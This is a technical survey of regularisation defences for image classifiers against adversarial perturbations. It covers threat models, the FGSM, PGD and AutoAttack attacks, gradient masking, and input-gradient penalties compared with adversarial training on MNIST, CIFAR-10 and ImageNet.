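# Regularising the input, middle layers and output of deep networks against adversarial perturbations

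## Adversarial perturbations and the three places a regulariser can act

A deep neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class from a grid of pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. Such a network can be accurate on ordinary test images and still misclassify an image that someone has changed to fool it, even when the change is too small for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrated this on GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs. Shifting the pixel values by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the predicted class.

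Among the many proposed defences, one family keeps the network's basic design and adds a regulariser to training, a term or constraint that here favours solutions less sensitive to perturbation. The regulariser can act on how the training loss responds to the input, on the hidden layers, or on the output scores and labels. Most of the evidence comes from small image collections, especially MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). Judging that evidence requires knowing what the attacker was allowed to do and how strong the attack was.

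### What the attacker may do

Write $z(x)$ for the vector of class scores, or logits, that the network computes for an input $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. For a correctly classified $x$, an adversarial example is any valid image $x'$ with

$$\arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and it is meaningful only for a specified norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. Common budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and they allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attacker may change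 a single value by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Robustness in one norm therefore does not carry over to the other. Neither norm describes human vision. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, defends the norm ball on the narrower ground that it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights and loss function, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or builds the attack on a substitute model and hopes it transfers. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also lists grey-box attackers, who know part of the model. Transfer is a threat, though a weaker one than direct access. In an MNIST experiment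 by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial examples made on a defended network fooled an undefended one 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for examples made on the undefended network.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. This is only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack may find examples that the named one missed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only the inputs for which a proof rules out every successful perturbation within the budget.

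### Attack algorithms

A linear model with score $w^\top x$ is the easiest place to see why such small changes are enough. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the input, which raises the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. Random noise of the same size per pixel shifts the score by only about 0.017, because its contributions mostly cancel. The effect of the attack grows with the number of pixels even though the budget per pixel stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are, by design, close enough to linear to inherit this weakness.

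Their fast gradient sign method, FGSM, applies the same step to the loss $L$ of a deep network:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

To first order the loss changes by $\delta^\top \nabla_x L$ under a perturbation $\delta$. Each pixel may move independently by up to $\varepsilon$, so the best choice follows the sign of the gradient everywhere, and the loss rises by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. (Under an ℓ2 budget the best step points along the gradient itself and the gain is $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$.) One step is crude, because the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the permitted region. Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

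$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta_t,\,y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings the perturbation back inside the budget after each step. Attackers usually start from a random point in the permitted region and often repeat the run from several such points.

PGD still leaves two choices open, and both can ruin a test. One is the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step the loss soon levels off, so that a large number of iterations says little about the strength of the attack. The other is the loss to maximise. Most attacks use the cross-entropy loss from training, whose gradient is

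$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$. When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the gradient all but disappears. Anyone can bring this about without making the network more robust. Take two classes whose scores differ by 4: the rival class has a probability of about 0.018. Multiply every score by 100 and no decision changes, but the probability drops to about $10^{-174}$, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The attacker then has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and others, where PGD met a gradient of zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the same attack work.

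The margin-based loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, avoids the probabilities and works on the scores directly:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}}(x,y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x) - z_y(x).$$

The margin-based loss is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the correct one. Using the same version of PGD on 43 defended models, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin-based loss, so changing only the loss lowered the measured accuracy by more than four points. The margin-based loss still scales with the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. They therefore divided the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels any common factor, and called the result the difference of logits ratio.

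AutoAttack, the standard test that came out of this work, runs four attacks with fixed settings. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with a step of twice the budget, and when too few recent steps have raised the loss, they halve the step size and resume from the best point found so far. One maximises cross-entropy, while the other uses the difference of logits ratio and targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, rather than the highest loss within a budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

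AutoAttack combines four attacks because they fail on different models. On some defences Croce and Hein tested, one or another of the four did very badly, but at least one always worked well. Even when two attacks break similar numbers of images, they may break different ones, and AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein presented it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, may still do better.

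### Adversarial training

The usual yardstick for every regulariser is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i\big).$$

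The inner maximisation searches for a damaging perturbation against the current weights $\theta$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it. Nobody solves the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so an attack is used to approximate the maximum. Zhao stresses that the result depends on how strong that attack is.

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical with FGSM, weighting clean and perturbed images equally. On MNIST, their network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another, as expected from the linear argument. But training on one-step attacks mostly improves resistance to one-step attacks. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that a simple two-stage attack breaks networks hardened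 with FGSM alone, and later work therefore trained on PGD examples. With seven PGD steps per batch, 80,000 training iterations take as much computation as 640,000 ordinary ones. Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy. Much of the interest in regularisers comes from the hope of getting the same robustness without these drawbacks.

A linear model shows how close the two approaches are, and where they part. Take logistic regression with labels $y = \pm 1$. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so adversarial training minimises the average of

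$$\log\!\big(1 + \exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b))\big).$$

This resembles a penalty on the size of the weights, but it sits inside the loss and fades once the network classifies an example by a wide enough margin, whereas a conventional weight penalty is added outside the loss and never fades. Goodfellow and colleagues found a large difference in practice. Adversarial training on MNIST worked well with a perturbation budget of 0.25, while an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept training error above 5%. Modern defences use more refined penalties, but it is still difficult to constrain the network no more than is needed to resist the attacker.

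### Gradient masking

A defence can also raise measured robust accuracy by weakening the attack used to measure it. In gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget, but gradients no longer guide an attacker to them well. Saturated probabilities can cause this, and so can a loss surface with many small local peaks, because PGD climbs the nearest peak and stops. Regularisers risk masking gradients because they reshape the loss or the scores that gradient attacks follow, and training that rewards small gradients may well produce masked ones.

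Several signs reveal gradient masking. One is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, even though the white-box attack has strictly more information. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and others with 79.28% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein found that FAB did not break a single image and the better of two PGD versions left 32.34% robust accuracy, while Square Attack, a black-box random search, left 20.44%. Large disagreement between losses is suspicious for the same reason, as is a robust accuracy that changes when the scores are merely rescaled. Croce and Hein also noticed that on masked models the best fixed step size for PGD was often the largest they tried, twice the budget, presumably because local gradients were of little use.

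Shafahi and colleagues, following Athalye and others, describe two further checks. The first is to remove the perturbation budget. An attacker who can replace the whole image should drive accuracy to zero, so if accuracy stays above zero, the optimisation has failed. The second is to add steps and random restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the original attack was too weak and the accuracy it gave was too high. Passing all these checks removes the common reasons for doubting the measured accuracy, but it does not prove robustness.

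Wang and colleagues use "gradient masking" for both this unwanted effect and a class of defences that hide or flatten gradients, some of them deliberately. From here on, the term refers only to the effect.

### Input, middle and output

In the same survey, Wang and colleagues group regularisers by where they act. The input group contains adversarial training and its variants, methods that add noise to the training images, and feature extraction, such as training a network on the edges in an image so that it relies less on texture. The middle group contains penalties and modules attached to hidden layers, and constraints on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The output group contains distillation (in which a network learns from the soft predictions of another network), changes to the loss function, and methods that estimate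 a certified region around each input. A fourth group, "across layers", contains the defences that they associate with gradient masking.

This grouping is a useful way to organise the literature, but its boundaries are conventional. The survey classifies the prototype conformity loss under output because it is a loss function, yet it pushes apart the hidden features of different classes at several depths of the network. The RP-Regularizer, which penalises the gradient of the loss at (projected) inputs, is listed under middle layers. MaxUp trains on the worst of several random variants of an image; the survey describes it as gradient-norm regularisation and lists it under input. The RP-Regularizer and MaxUp also appear in the fourth group.

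No amount of care would remove the ambiguity, because a network is a composition of functions. Consider three layers with weight matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output score with respect to every input value, is

$$J(x) = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 ,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices holding the slopes of the activation functions at $x$. A penalty on any gradient at the input is a penalty on this product, and training can reduce it by changing any of the three matrices. An "input" regulariser thus alters the weights of every layer. So does a penalty on the output scores.

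The following sections sort defences by the quantity they constrain, which is a firmer basis, regardless of which weights change. Input-side defences constrain how the loss responds to the input, through its gradient or curvature. Middle-layer defences constrain the amplification from layer to layer or the position of the hidden features. Output-side defences constrain either the difference between the outputs for a clean and a perturbed image, or the labels and the size of the scores.

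### A first-order estimate of the smallest successful perturbation

These quantities can look unrelated. A short calculation, which Shafahi and colleagues used to analyse adversarial training, brings most of them into one formula. Let $j$ be a wrong class. A perturbation $\delta$ makes the network prefer $j$ to the correct class $y$ when $z_j(x+\delta)$ exceeds $z_y(x+\delta)$. Replace both scores by their linear approximations at $x$ and the condition becomes

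$$z_y - z_j \;<\; -\,\delta^\top\big(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\big).$$

The attacker wants the right-hand side as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget the best choice is again a sign vector, $\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j)$, which makes the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1$. The attack therefore succeeds, in the linear approximation, once $\varepsilon$ exceeds

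$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}.$$

The numerator is the logit gap, which is the correct class's logit minus the rival class's. The denominator is the gradient gap, which measures how fast a well-chosen perturbation can reduce the logit gap. With more than two classes, the estimate for the image is the smallest ratio over all rival classes. For an ℓ2 attacker, the ℓ2 norm replaces the ℓ1 norm.

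Suppose a network has a logit gap of 4 and a gradient gap of 200 at some image. The estimate is 4/200 = 0.02, or about 5/255, so an attacker with the usual 8/255 should succeed. A second network with a logit gap of only 1 but a gradient gap of 25 has an estimate of 0.04, or about 10/255, and should survive. The less confident network is more robust here, so confidence does not measure robustness. Dividing all the first network's scores by ten reduces its logit gap to 0.4 and its gradient gap to 20, but the estimate stays at 0.02 because rescaling does not change the network's decisions. Rescaling can change how a cross-entropy attack behaves, which is why the size of the scores is so often related to masking.

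The estimate is only as good as the linear approximation, so the ratio is better for reasoning about mechanisms than for certifying robustness. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted 54.97% accuracy at 8/255, close to the 56.22% that Shafahi and colleagues measured under FGSM, but the same network's accuracy was only 45.84% under a 20-step PGD attack. For adversarially trained MNIST networks, with the much larger budget of 0.3, it predicted 56.73%, while accuracy under FGSM was 95.25%. That gap seems too large to call the estimate a good ballpark figure, as they do.

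Training can make a network more robust to adversarial perturbations in three ways. It can widen the gap between the correct logit and the others, shrink the gradients of the individual logits, or align those gradients so that a perturbation that lowers the correct logit also lowers the others and barely changes the gap.

A penalty on the gradient of the loss aims at the denominator, but less directly than one might think. Because the probabilities sum to one, the cross-entropy gradient given earlier is equal to

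$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big),$$

so that each rival's gradient difference enters with that rival's probability as its weight. Training can make this sum small by reducing the differences, which is what the defender wants, or by driving the probabilities of the rivals towards zero. The two networks above show how far this can mislead. With two classes, the fragile network has a loss gradient of size 0.018 × 200, or about 3.6, while the more robust one has 0.27 × 25, or about 6.7. Judged by the loss gradient alone, the wrong network wins. A penalty on curvature has a different purpose. It tries to keep the gradient from changing much within the budget, so that a first-order estimate at the clean image still holds where the attacker ends up.

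Lipschitz constraints in the middle of the network also act on the denominator, but they replace the gradient at one input with a bound that holds at every input. If the difference $z_y - z_j$ can change by at most $K$ times the size of the perturbation, then no perturbation smaller than $(z_y - z_j)/K$ can make class $j$ overtake class $y$. The ratio has the same form as before, but it is now a guarantee, though usually a pessimistic one. Constraints on hidden features are mainly meant to increase the numerator by separating the classes so widely inside the network that a perturbation cannot easily erase the correct class's lead. This helps only if the gradients do not grow in proportion.

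At the output, matching the predictions for a clean image and its perturbed copy directly limits how much of its lead the correct class loses over a finite step, without relying on the linear approximation. Softened labels and penalties on large scores shrink the logit gap, which by the formula should reduce robustness on its own. They can help only if they shrink the gradient gap by a larger factor. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks both gaps, but the gradient gap far more, and tested whether a penalty on the scores that needs little computation could do the same.

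## Penalising the gradient of the loss at the input

Penalties on a network's sensitivity to its input are about two decades older than the study of adversarial examples in deep networks. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted networks to do better on inputs outside the training set. They reasoned that a small change to the input should not change the output, and they wrote this requirement into training as an extra term in the loss. In the cross-entropy form that later work on robustness adopted, the objective is

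$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

The penalty uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Training uses only clean images. If it succeeds, the loss is nearly flat around each training image, so an attacker gains little from a small change to the image.

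### Which norm to penalise

The squared ℓ2 norm is a reasonable choice against small changes in general, but an attacker does not make changes in general. Write $g$ for the loss gradient $\nabla_x L$ at an image. To first order, the most that an attacker with budget ε can add to the loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\delta^\top g = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_*,\qquad \|g\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1}u^\top g .$$

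The quantity $\|g\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best $u$ is the sign vector that FGSM uses, so the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is also ℓ2. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change, so the attacker would change only the input value to which the loss is most sensitive, and the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, state the general rule that the defender should penalise the gradient in the dual of the attacker's norm.

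The choice of norm matters a great deal on large images. A typical ImageNet classifier takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 inputs. If every partial derivative of the loss is 0.001, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is about 150, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 4/255 can raise the loss by about 2.4 to first order. That is enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 90% to below 9%. The ℓ2 norm of the same gradient is only 0.39. A gradient with one entry of 0.39 and zeros everywhere else has the same ℓ2 norm, but the same attacker could use it to raise the loss by only 0.006. An ℓ2 penalty is the same for both gradients. It also limits the ℓ1 norm, but only loosely, because with this many inputs the ℓ1 norm can be up to 388 times the ℓ2 norm.

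Whether to square the norm is a separate choice. A fixed limit on the perturbation's size leads to the plain norm, as above. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, obtained the squared norm by allowing a perturbation of any size $t$ but subtracting $t^2/2c$ from the attacker's objective. Ignoring curvature, the attacker then maximises $t\|g\|_* - t^2/2c$, chooses $t = c\|g\|_*$ and gains $\tfrac{c}{2}\|g\|_*^2$. They used this softer limit because a fixed one can miss an adversarial example just outside it. In training, the squared penalty pushes hardest on the images with the steepest loss and less as the gradient shrinks, whereas the plain norm pushes equally hard at every gradient size.

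### The second backward pass

Ordinary training runs the network forwards to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient for the weights. A gradient penalty needs more, because training must also find out how the input gradient itself would change with the weights. For the ℓ1 norm this means

$$\nabla_\theta \|\nabla_x L\|_1 = \sum_j \mathrm{sign}\!\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}.$$

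The full matrix of second derivatives would have a row for every input value and a column for every weight, making it far too large to store, but only the weighted sum is needed. Automatic differentiation software can compute this sum directly by recording the first backward pass as if it were part of the network and then backpropagating through the whole record. The method is called double backpropagation because of this second pass.

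Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, report that training with the gradient penalty takes five passes through the network per batch, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. On their hardware, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the gradient penalty, 0.75 seconds with ordinary training and 2.94 seconds with adversarial training.

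Finlay and Oberman avoided the second-order computation with a finite difference. Let $d$ be the gradient direction scaled to length 1, and take a short step $h$ along it:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

One ordinary backward pass gives $d$. The program then holds $d$ fixed and backpropagates through the two loss values in the usual way. For an ℓ∞ attacker, $d$ is the sign of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of inputs, and the quotient approximates the ℓ1 norm up to a constant that λ can absorb. Finlay and Oberman measured a gain in speed of roughly 10% on networks of the size used for MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10 networks. The approximation also has a side effect that they welcomed. Because the step has a finite length, the quotient includes some of the loss's curvature as well as its slope, and training reduces both. (Penalties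 designed for curvature alone are a defence in their own right.)

### Early tests on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) ran the first substantial test of double backpropagation as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They used the squared ℓ2 penalty to train a small convolutional network on MNIST, on greyscale house numbers and on notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). For comparison, they trained the same network with FGSM adversarial training and with defensive distillation from an earlier copy of itself.

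Their main attacks were FGSM and a targeted variant that takes one step towards a chosen wrong class. They made adversarial examples on every model and tested them on every other. The penalised networks resisted examples made on other models well. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to the budget of 0.3 used in training, and the gradient penalty was generally better beyond that. Distillation was a clear case of gradient masking. On two of the three datasets, the distilled network's gradients underflowed to zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged and the network looked robust, but examples made on any other model fooled it.

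These results are little evidence of how the defence would fare against a determined attacker. Transferred examples are an easier test than white-box attacks, to which Ross and Doshi-Velez conceded the penalised networks seemed vulnerable. A small gradient also most directly weakens attacks that take a single step along it, even if the loss rises steeply a little further from the input. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ by accuracy on black-box FGSM examples from the validation set, which favours the defence on nearly the same test that they then reported. They also used two iterative attacks but did not report accuracy for them.

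The Jacobian-based saliency map approach changes a few pixels at a time until the network predicts a chosen class. Without a limit on the total change, it succeeds by construction. Against the penalised networks, however, the altered digits often looked like the attacker's target digit, and people in a small study rated the resulting mistakes as more legitimate. These results suggest that the penalty changed what the networks responded to rather than merely hiding their gradients, but they do not measure robust accuracy.

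Another result points to a relation between the gradient penalty and adversarial training. On the house numbers, networks trained with both defences resisted white-box attacks and ordinary black-box attacks better than networks trained with either alone, and gradient-penalised and adversarially trained networks failed on different images. But no network in the comparison withstood adversarial examples made on a gradient-penalised model.

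### How close the penalty is to adversarial training

If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, then

$$L\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big) = L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1 .$$

The left-hand side is the loss that one-step adversarial training minimises, and the right-hand side is the penalised loss with weight ε. Finlay and colleagues use the equation to interpret one-step adversarial training as a gradient penalty. The equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses that Goodfellow and colleagues used corresponds, to first order, to a weight of ε/2. Training with the finite-difference penalty becomes FGSM training if the finite-difference step reaches the edge of the permitted region and the penalty is weighted accordingly.

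At realistic perturbation budgets, one-step adversarial training and the gradient penalty behave differently. One-step training lowers the loss at a single distant point, so a network can learn a curved loss surface that is low at that point but high between it and the clean image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues observed this on ImageNet. After 57 epochs, a network trained with FGSM from random starting points had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps. The same architecture trained with a gradient penalty did not collapse in 100 epochs. The penalty doesn't depend on the loss at a distant point, so a network can't exploit it in the same way. However, it constrains the slope only at the clean image and relies on the loss surface staying smooth from there outwards.

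Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of the first-order argument for binary classification by networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. They studied an objective close to adversarial training, with weight decay, and let the perturbation budget shrink to zero while the amount of data and the width of the network grew. At suitable rates, the solutions approach an optimal classifier that also minimises the average dual norm of its input gradient plus a measure of complexity. For ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm is ℓ1, which tends to favour gradients with many entries near zero, and they offer this as the reason the gradients of adversarially trained networks look sparse. Because the theorem concerns vanishing budgets and exact or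 nearly exact solutions, it is better support for the choice of norm than a guide to how a deep network will behave at a budget of 8/255.

### Bounds, and a first attempt on ImageNet

A small gradient at the clean image guarantees nothing unless something also limits how wrong the linear approximation can be. Finlay and Oberman made this explicit. Let $M(x)$ be the margin-based loss, which is negative for a correct answer. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed its linear approximation, over all images and all perturbations within the budget. Then

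$$M(x+v) \;\le\; M(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla M(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every } \|v\|\le\varepsilon,$$

and no perturbation smaller than ε can change the answer if

$$\frac{-M(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla M(x)\|_*}\;\ge\;\varepsilon .$$

With logits as the scores, $-M(x)$ is the logit gap to the nearest rival and the denominator is the gradient gap. The formula is therefore the earlier first-order estimate of the smallest successful perturbation, with a correction that makes it a guarantee. A robust network needs a wide logit gap, a small gradient gap and a small approximation error. The formula also explains why distillation at a high temperature fails. Distillation shrinks the gradient, but it also shrinks the gap between the outputs.

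The bound is difficult to use for two reasons. Training penalises the gradient of the cross-entropy rather than that of the margin, and the cross-entropy gradient can shrink just because the network becomes more confident. More seriously, nobody can compute $\omega(\varepsilon)$ exactly for a deep network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling and by fitting a statistical distribution to the largest errors they found. They rightly call the result heuristic. For their more strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network, the estimated bound allowed at most 55.30% error at a budget of 8/255, but their attacks reached 58.69%.

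Finlay and Oberman used far stronger attacks than the 2017 tests did. On 1,000 images from each dataset, they ran PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a black-box attack that needs only the predicted class, and an attack that does not rely on local gradients, and kept the most successful attack result for each image. The CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU and a squared ℓ1 penalty, and had the following accuracies, converted here from error rates.

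| CIFAR-10 training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ 2/255 (%) | ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 5.22 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.15 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.82 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.10 |

The penalty clearly improves robustness, because accuracy at 8/255 rises from about 1% to about 41% under attacks that do not all depend on gradients. Finlay and Oberman are too generous, though, in calling it "competitive with adversarial training". They describe the gap as about 5%, which fits the network adversarially trained at 2/255, but the one trained at 8/255 is 12.7 points ahead at 8/255. Even the network trained at 2/255 beats both penalised networks in every accuracy column. The penalty's advantage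 is that it takes less than half the training time.

Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet with a squared ℓ2 penalty. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes, which is more lenient than the usual measure. With λ = 1, this accuracy rose from 9.79% to 47.21% at 2/255 but was only 4.07% at 8/255, and clean accuracy fell from 93.06% to 89.74%. The ℓ2 penalty is the wrong one for an ℓ∞ attacker, as the example with 150,528 inputs suggests. It looked better against the ℓ2 attacker it was designed for, increasing the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network from 0.55 to 1.75. Training took 33.9 hours on four graphics cards, about two-thirds longer than ordinary training, which was little compute for the time. The experiment showed that the method could scale, but not how good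 it was, because they had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare with.

### Smooth activations and a much stronger result

In 2024 Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revisited the penalty with a modern architecture. They trained a Swin Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates the patches to one another within local windows. They began from a network already trained on ImageNet and continued for 100 epochs with the objective

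$$0.8\,L(x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{4}{255},\;\; \sigma = 0.225 .$$

The factor $1/\sigma$ accounts for the scaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The penalty has a weight of 1.5ε relative to the ordinary loss, so to first order this is equivalent to training against an attacker with a budget of 6/255 rather than 4/255. The larger budget may partly make up for the rise in the loss that a linear approximation misses.

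The penalised network had 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The same architecture trained against three-step PGD, with the best training recipe then available, had 56.12%. Clean accuracy was 77.78% with the penalty and 77.20% with adversarial training, down from 84.19% without a defence. The penalty thus achieved about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation, and without training on perturbed images. The difference almost disappeared at smaller budgets, where the penalised network had 66.20% against 67.38% at 2/255, and 72.04% against 72.46% at 1/255, although a network adversarially trained for those budgets might have done better. Raising the weight of the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4, and lowering that of the ordinary loss to match, increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

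Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had done so much worse because of the activation function. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while GeLU and SiLU, which are common in newer networks, follow a similar path but bend smoothly. To isolate the effect, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced every ReLU with one of the smooth functions. This destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained it for three epochs, and they gave the ReLU version the same three epochs. Then they trained one copy of each network for 50 epochs with the gradient penalty and another with adversarial training.

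| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Activation | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

A smooth activation adds one or two points to adversarial training and more than 23 to the gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the input gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent on the penalty is not guaranteed to work. In the Jacobian $W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1$ from the three-layer example, ReLU makes every diagonal entry of $D_1$ and $D_2$ either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the weights almost never alters them. The derivative of the penalty therefore reflects how the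 weights scale the gradient, but not which hidden units might switch on or off. With a smooth activation, the entries vary continuously, so training can adjust them too.

The comparison is well controlled, but it does not prove that the penalty cannot work with ReLU. The ReLU network lost most of its clean accuracy as well as being less robust, which suggests that optimisation failed at that penalty strength. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that even smooth networks collapse similarly if the early learning rate is too high or the optimiser does not adapt its step sizes, and they did not tune a separate training recipe for ReLU. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks did gain robustness on CIFAR-10, where the images are much smaller. Their use of a finite difference may have helped, because a finite step can cross a kink in the loss and measure the change in slope beyond it.

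The smoothest activation is not necessarily the best. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation bends in networks they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side. SiLU's largest second derivative is 0.5, so the best activations were considerably closer to ReLU than SiLU is. They ran each setting once and did not train with gradient penalties, for which the best range could well be different.

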